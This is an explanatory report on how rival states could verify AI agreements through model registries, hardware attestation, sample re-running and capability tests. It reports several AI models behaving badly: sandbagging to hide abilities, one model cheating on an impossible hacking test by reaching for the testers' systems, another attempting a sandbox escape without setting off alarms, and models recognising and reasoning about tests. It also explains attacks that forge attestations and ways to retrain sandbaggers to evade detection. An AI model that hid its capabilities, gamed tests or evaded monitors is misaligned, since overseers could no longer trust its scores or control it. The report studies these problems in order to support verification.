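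Publishing the code would also help every other country and company train more capable models with less compute. Showing it only to a small group of experts from the main states would avoid much of this problem. In either case, a matching fingerprint proves that the state revealed the code it registered, not that it used this code to train the model.

### What foreign governments can learn from existing registries

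China has the largest filing system. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people file through local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, China Daily, 2025) and to 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

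By February 28, 2026, there were 796 filed services and 481 registered applications, many of them products built on models that others had filed. Another 72 services and 49 applications followed in March and April, bringing the totals to 868 and 530. The February figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026), which also reports that products must display their model's name and their filing or registration number. Regulators can take down public services that haven't filed, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes.

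A foreign government can learn from the published lists which AI services are on the Chinese market and who provides them, but it learns little about the most capable models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* explains that the system is designed to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability. The system generally doesn't show updates to a model, and it doesn't cover companies' internal systems, military research or overseas operations. Filing and registration typically take two to five months. The time horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 in that time at the recent rate measured by METR.

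The EU's notification duty is closer to what an arms-control registry would need. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. A foreign government could learn the models' names from this list, but the Commission has to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

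Under New York's RAISE Act, developers register themselves rather than their models. The act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and the companies have until January 1, 2027, to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

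The disclosure statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but a foreign intelligence service could compile the same list itself. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

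A foreign government would learn more from the reports that the law requires when a company releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The bill text from the New York State Senate requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. But they may redact these reports to protect trade secrets or US national security, and each company sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. A rival state could hardly accept that in a treaty, since the inspected party would decide which of its models to report.

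The state also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, by default every three months, but these are confidential. Sharing such material would require some arrangements even among US states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

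A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). None of these systems currently gives a foreign government the fingerprints it would need to recognize a model.

### Models that a state never declares

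If inspectors find a model in use and can establish its fingerprint, which is a technical problem of its own, they can look for it in the registry. If it isn't there, the state has either broken the agreement or failed to log an update. But the registry can't help inspectors find a model that a state trained in a building nobody inspects and never declared.

Domestic registries can enforce registration more easily because commercial models need customers. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that any advanced model they use is registered, so a developer that failed to register would lose sales as well as face a fine. This check would not catch an army using its own unregistered model, because the army has no outside customers.

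Nuclear inspectors can compare the material a plant declares with the amount it should have, given what it received, used and produced, and investigate any shortage. This method can't detect a copied model, because copying leaves the original in place. The nearest equivalent is checking whether the declared training runs account for all the computing a state's chips could have done, which requires a reliable chip count.

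Registration mainly deters concealment by states that expect inspectors or spies to find their models some other way. A state that is confident it can hide one model loses little by registering all the others, and those accurate entries may make its declaration look complete.

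## Proving that the tested model is the one in use, without exposing secrets

A registered fingerprint is useful only if inspectors can tell which model a state is running. Otherwise the state could register a weak model and submit it for testing while its laboratories or armed forces use a stronger one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) lists three requirements for testing a rival's model: inspectors must have the right model, neither side's secrets may leak, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. Designing a test that brings out everything a model can do is a long-term scientific problem. Identifying the model and protecting secrets are narrower engineering problems, but they conflict because the simplest way to identify the model a state is using is to look inside its computers, which could expose its secrets.

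The inspected state has to keep its model's weights secret, and the inspecting state its test questions. If the inspected state sees the questions, it can train its model to get them wrong and score below a capability cap.

### Testing a model inside protected hardware

The most discussed solution is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip meant to run only approved code and to hide the data from the machine's operator. Cloud companies already sell this feature as *confidential computing*, so that customers can process private data on machines they don't own. A test between two states would go roughly like this:

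1. Both governments read and approve the program that will ask the questions and score the answers. The inspected state supplies the code that runs its model. If that code is secret, the inspecting state sees only its fingerprint.
2. The machine starts in protected mode. Its processors record which software they have loaded and sign the record with private keys tied to the manufacturer. This signed record is an *attestation*. Each government checks the signatures and confirms that the software is what it approved.
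3. The inspected state then sends its weights and the inspecting state sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the protected software can read them.
4. The software computes a fingerprint of the weights and the code, runs the test, and releases a signed statement with the fingerprint and the score. Nothing else leaves the machine.
5. Inspectors later request a signed fingerprint from the machines that run the state's models in ordinary use, and compare it with the one from the test.

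A match covers only the machines that inspectors ask about, so a state could run the tested model on those and a stronger one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could require every deployed model to run in a trusted execution environment. Harack and colleagues would also have the hardware prove which models it has ever loaded into memory. Under either rule, inspectors would still need a chip count to show that no machines are missing.

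Besides the weights, the inspectors have to compare the code and settings that control how much computation the model gets for each question.

The deployed model may also differ from the tested one because, as Scher and Thiergart note, companies often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a tamper-resistant log, which could show that the deployed model is the tested one plus a small number of changes. The version log described earlier for model registries could serve this purpose if the hardware signed each entry.

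### From one chip to a whole rack

When Scher and Thiergart published their analysis in November 2024, Nvidia's confidential computing worked on only one AI chip at a time. It therefore couldn't be used to test the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them.

This limit no longer applies. NVIDIA added a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, although it leaves the data moving between those chips unencrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links as well. Eight B200s, which are Blackwell chips with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, hold about 1.46 terabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model and the data it produces while working.

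The next step is to protect a whole rack as a single system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one with 72 of its Rubin AI chips and 36 main processors. Partners were due to start offering it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

Protection no longer slows AI workloads much if the system is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads on one eight-chip server with protection on and off. With a good configuration, protection made running a model about 1–3% slower and training 10–13% slower. With poor configurations, the slowdown was 30–40%. The study assumed the system was secure and measured only the effect on speed.

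Attestation does not yet fully cover these larger systems. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using several Blackwell B300 chips can verify the main processor and the AI chips, but not the software that manages the network between them or the routes it has set. Inspectors could therefore verify every chip without knowing exactly how data traveled among them. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia said that one challenge of moving to whole racks is attesting dozens of chips and switches as a single trusted system.

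### What each side has to trust

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the company that controls the signing keys. Nvidia's system relies on Nvidia chips and on main processors from Intel or AMD, and all three companies are American. China would have to believe that none of them had given US intelligence a key or a hidden way in. It would have difficulty checking this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's design, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

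The inspected state also has to trust the chip to keep the model's weights secure. The weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, because decrypting them for each use would slow the chip down too much. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that they are protected by rules about which code may read that memory.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. Chipmakers designed confidential computing mainly to protect customers from a cloud provider's software and administrators, not from a government that can take the server apart. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside the system's scope, though it is meant to stop simpler ones, including devices attached to the memory connections to read data.

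Even that has proved difficult on the Intel and AMD processors that Nvidia's system depends on. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built such a device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine whose official security status was up to date, which let them sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's check by using a genuine attestation from a different computer while their own work ran unprotected.

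Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. In its public response, Intel (2025) maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts. An attacker can install it during one brief visit, after which the attack runs entirely in software. On Intel machines, the researchers made a system with altered software pass as the approved one. They could also interfere with protected systems on AMD machines.

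These attacks matter more between states than for most cloud customers, because an inspected state that owns the server can spend months attacking it. It could run a strong model while sending inspectors a forged statement that a weak one is running, or read the secret questions during a test. If the inspecting state owned the server instead, the same weaknesses would put the model's weights at risk. Harack and colleagues conclude that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines any control built into hardware. They would assume a system has security holes unless it has survived years or decades of extreme scrutiny.

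Inspectors also need to know which machine is responding to them. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden could divert a connection to a compromised machine while the customer believed it had verified a genuine one. The attestation protocol checks a machine's software but not its location. None of the seven ways the team tried of tying the attestation to the connection prevented the attack.

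Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from specific, listed processors in places known to be physically secure. Harack and colleagues propose having observers follow the chips from the factory to the server room. Both measures require people or cameras on site, which removes much of the appeal of checking a rival remotely.

A protected chip would still be considerably safer in a jointly guarded room than in the inspected state's own building. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, so the chance of beating both is 1% if the checks are independent. Guards and chips aren't fully independent, though, because bribing a guard to let a technician into the server room may defeat both.

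### The alternatives

Other methods depend less on the inspected state's hardware. Each does some of the work.

| Method | Does it identify the model in use? | Main danger to secrets | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, unless someone tampers with the machine | The machine's owner may read the weights or questions | Running a model is 1–3% slower | On sale, but not secure against states |
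| Jointly trusted data center | Not by itself | Tampered equipment inside the building | A guarded site and its staff | Needs building |
| Re-running a sample of work | Yes, for work that inspectors know about | Weights and user data enter the checking site | Extra computation and stored records | Pilots |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for each answer proved | The inspected state sees the questions | Very heavy computation | Too slow for routine use |
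| Human inspectors | Partly, if they can see what is running | Whatever the inspectors remember | Staff and security | Possible now, with consent |

Two states could create a jointly trusted data center by equipping a building together, inspecting everything that goes into it, and releasing only results that both have approved. A site used only for testing could start small, because a single eight-chip server can hold a very large model. Tests involving long tasks would need more servers or more time.

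Such a site is better at protecting secrets than at showing which model is in use. Scher and Thiergart point out that the inspected state still chooses which model file to bring. The guards at the door can't tell whether the state's army uses the same model.

If a model is sold to the public, inspectors can repeat the test through the ordinary service and see whether the model does about as well. They would have to sign up without identifying themselves, because a provider can give different customers different settings. This method doesn't work for models that a state keeps for internal use.

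**Re-running a sample.** A broader check is to repeat some of the state's ordinary work. The state records fingerprints of the inputs and outputs as its models run. The inspecting state later picks some of these records at random, and a checking site runs the same inputs through the weights that the state submitted for testing. If the outputs match, those weights did the work. The state has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will pick, so it can't falsify only those.

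Suppose a state uses a different model for a fraction *f* of its recorded work, and inspectors re-run *n* pieces. The chance that they miss every one of the false records is

(1 − f)^n

If the other model does 1% of the work, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, however large the data center is. But if it does one job in 10,000, inspectors need about 30,000 checks for the same chance. A state that kept a dangerous model for a few important operations might escape detection for a long time.

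Getting outputs to match is difficult as well. Small differences in how chips round and add numbers can change a word in the output, and every later word may then change. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition should be possible, but say it will take effort.

The inspected state could also leave work out of its records. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a design for addressing this, from a workshop of about 40 people. The inspected state declares its work, and the inspecting state checks the declarations with devices added outside the chips, such as taps on the network cables. It runs these checks on a separate group of computers with tightly restricted outgoing connections. The design is meant to work without either side trusting the other's chips.

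Small versions already exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan, and publishes its results, including failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but working in a research cluster is much easier than working in a rival's military data center.

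A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The inspected state could prove that weights with a given fingerprint produced a given answer. The inspecting state would check the proof on its own computer, so it wouldn't need to trust the rival's hardware.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion weights would take nearly eight hours on the same hardware. Proving 300 sampled answers would then take about 2,300 machine-hours, or roughly a day on 100 machines. A government could manage that for short answers, but a model working through a long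 task produces far more text to prove. Harack and colleagues judged that hardware attestation was fast enough to use at scale and that zero-knowledge proofs were not.

A proof keeps only the weights secret. The inspected state has to read the questions to answer them on its own machines. Proving that one model answered the questions also doesn't show that the state isn't using another model elsewhere.

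For now, the most promising arrangement is to test the model at a site both sides trust, then re-run samples of the inspected state's ordinary work there with the same weights to check whether the tested model is the one the state actually uses. Neither step relies on an attestation from a server the inspected state controls. But the state must bring its weights and some of its users' data into a building that its rival helped to equip.

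### Inspectors and outside evaluators

Human inspectors can start before any of this hardware is ready. They could run the tests themselves or watch the developer's staff run them. They can also investigate more freely than an approved program in a trusted execution environment, because a thorough test may involve training the model further or examining its internal activity, and it is hard to specify every step of that in advance.

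METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw *chains of thought*, the text they write while working through a problem. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

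The pilot shows that competing developers were willing to let an outsider examine their most capable internal models. It is weaker evidence that a state would let a rival's inspectors do the same.

A company chooses its evaluator and helps set the terms. If someone from METR leaked Anthropic's methods, Anthropic could sue, and METR would probably lose its access at every AI company. But a foreign inspector works for a government that may badly want those methods and would protect anyone who brought them home, even if they had only memorized them.

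The rival government would have the opposite worry about an evaluator picked by the company. It would want its own people to see the evidence and would have little reason to accept redactions by the company it suspects. Readers of the pilot report have to take METR's word that the companies removed nothing else important, and a government deciding whether to halt its own AI program would probably want more assurance.

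Scher and Thiergart warn that even with access, inspectors may struggle to be confident that they are seeing the code that is really running. To reduce leaks, they suggest that inspectors live on site and have limited communication with their home country. They also raise the possibility of a jointly built AI system running the tests instead of a foreign inspector. Both governments would then have to trust that system, which is itself hard to verify.

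### When the questions are a way of spying

Keeping the questions secret lets the inspecting state misuse them. Harack and colleagues imagine a test of whether a model can recognize a particular camouflage pattern on military equipment. The answer, which has nothing to do with the agreement, could expose a weakness in the inspected state's armed forces.

Restricting what leaves the test protects the weights much better than it protects a small secret, such as whether the model recognizes the camouflage. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. A record of which of 1,000 answers were right contains at most 1,000 bits, so nobody could extract a useful copy of the model from it. But that record could reveal whether the model recognizes the camouflage, because that is a single bit.

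The inspected state can't protect its secrets by removing its model's military training before the test, because the tested weights would no longer be the ones in use. If it reads the questions first, it can prepare the model to fail them. It could insist that a program screen them instead, but the inspecting state would then want to check that program, and so on. Harack and colleagues suggest several partial solutions but don't claim to have a full one.

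Assessors from neutral countries could read the questions and reject any that went beyond the agreement. This is probably the easiest remedy to understand and negotiate. But the assessors would learn secrets from both sides, which would make them attractive targets for spies.

Programs could do some of the screening of the inspecting state's questions. If the programs are public, a state can design its questions to get past them, though this takes effort. Several countries could instead write private programs and compare the results, and people could step in when the programs disagreed. The inspecting state could also be required to file a fingerprint of its questions before seeing the program that would screen them. A state trying to get past the program would then risk getting caught or having to refuse a reasonable check. Each program would lose much of its value after one use, because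 everyone would know how it worked.

Another suggestion is for the inspecting state to declare exactly what its test measures. Checkers would then replace random parts of the test with openly developed questions on the same subject. If the results changed sharply, the declaration was probably false. Ten questions hidden among 1,000 about biology would easily go undetected, since replacing them would barely change the score.

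That suggests combining the replacements with a rule that only the total score leaves the machine. Ten hidden questions could then change the score by at most one percentage point, so the inspecting state would learn very little. To learn more, it would have to fill much of the test with hidden questions, which the replacements would be likely to expose. Both states would need to approve the scoring code, or the inspecting state could give its hidden questions extra weight. They would also have to limit repeat tests, because subtracting the scores of two tests that differ by one question can reveal the answer to that question.

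## Testing a model whose owner may want a low score

Once both states are satisfied that the right model is on the test machine, they have to interpret its score. A score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a model that fails under the test conditions may still have the ability.

Even the lower bound assumes that the model solved the tasks honestly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. A model that finds the answers by cheating gets credit for a skill it may not have. The inspected state could lose a valuable model over such a score, so it has as much reason as the inspectors to want someone to read the transcripts.

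### What a score of 42% can rule out

Suppose an agreement bans any model that can solve more than 50% of a large pool of tasks. Inspectors draw 200 tasks at random, and the model solves 84 of them, or 42%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one random draw to another, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.035

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so its upper end is 42% plus 6.8 points, or about 49%. The model appears to comply narrowly.

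This interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the inspectors drew. With 2,000 tasks and the same score, its upper end would fall to about 44%. But if the model is scoring ten points below its ability, it can solve 52% of the pool. A larger test would only estimate the lowered score more precisely, because the underperformance affects the score whichever tasks are drawn.

To allow for an owner hiding ten percentage points of a model's score, as well as for sampling error, the states would have to treat any score above about 33% on a 200-task test as a possible violation. But the ten points would be a guess about the inspected state's skill and honesty, and no statistical formula can improve it.

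### Four explanations for a low score

The simplest explanation is that the model can't do the tasks.

A model may also score low because the testers didn't bring out what it can do. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A model with unclear instructions, too little time or a broken tool will fail tasks it could otherwise complete, even if everyone involved is honest.

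A low score may also come from *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. The developer can arrange this, for example by training the model to do badly during tests. The model may also sandbag without anyone asking it to, because its training gave it some reason to avoid a high score. Both governments would want to know about that case, since the model would be misleading its owner too.

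Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could produce a sandbagging model by accident. If the developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge with a method that is too shallow, the knowledge may still be there but no longer show up on tests. An honest state could then submit a model that it believes is harmless.

Models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but there is not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report on AI trends. Researchers have seen strategic underperformance in scenarios they built to provoke it. The lack of evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is only mildly reassuring, because models have improved a great deal since that report.

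Refusals also lower scores, but they are easy to see. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could get out of a simulated restricted environment without setting off an alarm. The model refused in 64% of all its test runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the most weakly guarded environment, it succeeded in 45% of the runs where it tried. If it also refused 64% of the time there, counting refusals as failures would cut its score to about 16%. A capability limit should use the 45%, because whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing. When Taylor and colleagues did this, refusal rates fell to nearly zero.

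### How far honest testers disagree

Governments have got quite different scores from the same model even when they were trying to agree. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its members include the United States but not China.

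*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the network's pilot, in which the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on the same public benchmarks.

| Test | US | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 96.4% | 94.8% | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% |
| Reading comprehension (a combined accuracy score) | 82.7% | 73.3% | 77.5% |

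The institutes shared their code and the model's outputs to find out why their mathematics results differed. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. Rival states would need to share the same material to settle a dispute, and the outputs could reveal secret test questions.

The gap in reading comprehension came from elicitation. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and got a score 9.4 points above the UK's. A gain of that size would take the model in the example above from 42% to just over the 50% limit, although nobody had hidden anything.

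*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the network's second exercise, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

The same nine participants ran the third exercise, on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The participants ran the tasks in nine languages and had both people and AI models grade the results. The AI graders disagreed with the people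 on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. If each state used its own AI grader, the states could disagree about many of the results even if no one suspected sandbagging.

In the other part, the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce on each task, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Asking one model for more explicit reasoning lowered its success rate on the easier set of tasks from 67.5% to 62%. Getting a model to perform at its best is largely trial and error, and a method that helps one model can hurt another.

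The number of attempts mattered more. On roughly half of the easier tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An agreement therefore has to specify both how many attempts and how much computation the model gets.

Seah and colleagues also found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. In the 200-task example, that would be 15 to 46 of the 116 failures. If the model had solved all of those tasks in a working environment, its score would have been between 49.5% and 65%. That is an extreme assumption, because the faulty tasks could still be solved in other ways. But an inspected state that supplied the test machines could cause such faults on purpose and call them accidents.

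Careful elicitation also uses up tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, adjusting the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. Prompts adjusted on the same tasks used for scoring may suit those tasks in particular and give a misleading result. If inspectors had only 200 tasks and kept 50 for the score, a result of 42% would have an upper bound of about 56%, which is above the limit. To score the model on 200 unseen tasks, they would need roughly 670 to 1,000 in all.

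### An experiment with hidden sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues, who work at AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models built to fool them. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. A "blue team" of about the same size had to say which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

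The red team made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each performed worse than it could unless its input contained a secret trigger, which the red team used to show that it still had the ability. The tasks were hacking challenges, reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe. Cedar sandbagged on most of them by imitating a much smaller model, while Oak sandbagged only on the hacking challenges. The three honest models were decoys, and two of them had strange but harmless habits.

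| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

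In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It judged only Oak correctly, and it was more suspicious of Oak's performance on reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, than on hacking. It also declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy.

Black-box testing, which meant reading the models' answers, didn't expose Cedar, because its mistakes looked like those of the small model it imitated. It also cast suspicion on honest models. An automated reviewer suspected Baobab of aiming for half marks on the science questions because it scored 49.9%. The same approach had caught one of two sandbaggers, with no false accusations, in an easier trial game where the sandbaggers were cruder and the honest models had no strange habits.

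The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, to see whether any produced a suspicious improvement. The team rightly became more suspicious of Oak when its hacking score rose 8 points. But Cedar improved less than some of the honest models, and the team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious gain from an ordinary one.

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, in this case one associated with deception. Probe readings were clearly higher for Cedar on many tasks, which makes this the most successful method of the first phase. But the probes didn't work on Oak, and Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the Cedar result.

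In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's performance above the level that the secret trigger unlocked, and the blue team confidently identified Cedar.

The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks, so it missed Oak. It now had two of the five models right, still worse than chance. After the game, the researchers found that training on a single hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The trigger raised it by only 13, so the training did more than recover what Oak was hiding.

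Training a model on one kind of task didn't always reveal sandbagging on another. Cedar's hacking score rose by 17 points after training on a science question, but Oak's didn't improve when the blue team trained it on reasoning puzzles or programming. Inspectors would therefore need a demonstration for every kind of task the agreement covers.

Training also improved the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and a small model that the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. A large improvement after training therefore does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

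This is a bigger problem for accusing a state of cheating than for enforcing a cap. If one demonstration and a short training run add ten points to a model's score, its owner could gain those points at any time. If the agreement defined its limit as the model's score after a fixed amount of training, inspectors wouldn't need to prove that anyone had hidden anything. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend, for now, that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging instead of relying on detection.

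The demonstrations have to come from different tasks than the scored tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

### Would training work against a state?

A government laboratory could prepare much more thoroughly than three or four researchers. The game's rules also barred the red team from training its models to evade probes, a restriction a state would not face. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a secret trigger may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

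Their method also needs correct demonstrations, which may not exist for the tasks that matter most. If the model being tested is the most capable in the world, no stronger model can write them. People could write them for short tasks, but a 100-hour research project may have no single correct solution, and a worked example of building a biological weapon would be dangerous.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs no demonstrations. But if the model always fails, the training has no successes to strengthen. A model could also perform well whenever it recognized that it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

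A follow-up study shows how quickly a determined developer could learn to evade detection. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to fail mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit. One model's accuracy fell from 54% to 2%. At first, a statistical check of the model's answers detected the difference with a score of 0.978, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers retrained the model twice to evade the check, the score fell to 0.560. Each retraining took minutes on a single machine.

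Soopal and colleagues also tried to restore the hidden ability by training the model on 50 correct solutions without mentioning an audit, but its accuracy in audits fell from 4% to 1%. This is consistent with the earlier success, because Taylor and colleagues trained their models on the test tasks in the same form as in the test. Inspectors should therefore keep every detail of the scored test in place during training, even those that seem irrelevant.

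Probes did badly too. They flagged 99% of the examples from models that Soopal and colleagues had fine-tuned honestly, which suggests the probes were detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes vary from model to model and generalize poorly between types of deception.

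Better research may help model owners as well as inspectors. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its explanation of how sandbagging works could help auditors expose hidden abilities or help someone train a model to resist such audits.

Training on correct demonstrations is still the best method available. None of these studies describes a large model that resisted this training when the demonstrations matched the test. But the studies cover only a handful of modified open models, most of them small, so they are weak evidence about what a state could build with a year to prepare.

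### Models that recognize tests

A model that can detect when someone is testing it has the information it would need to sandbag. A developer could also use the cues that reveal a test to trigger sandbagging.

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

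A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioral audits and found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's behavior changed.

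Both figures come from tests of how models behave, not what they can do, so neither shows that Mythos 5.2 holds back on capability tests. But awareness this common makes it hard to check whether it does. The obvious method is to compare the model's scores on tasks where it suspected a test with its scores on tasks where it didn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of 200 tasks, the second group would have only eight tasks.

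Inspectors can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. In experiments reported in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models that underperformed nearly always wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so, and replacing that reasoning with an ordinary version restored the correct answers.

This check is becoming less reliable as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result for earlier models was about six minutes. Deciding to give a wrong answer probably takes much less reasoning than solving these problems.

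More realistic tests would help. Seah and colleagues found that some agents noticed they were in a simulation, partly because of how the tools looked, and they recommend copying the formats of real platforms. Inspectors could also base some tasks on the state's ordinary work, if it agreed to share the records.

### An order of work for inspectors

1. **Agree on the terms.** Before the test, the states settle the pool of tasks, the tools, the computation and attempts allowed per task, the scoring rules and the treatment of refusals. They also settle what happens at each score, because neither side will compromise easily once it knows the result.
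2. **Get enough access.** Inspectors need to write the prompts, switch off safeguards, read the model's full reasoning and train a copy of its weights. The work should take place at a site both sides trust, and the trained copy should never leave it, since it may be more capable than the original.
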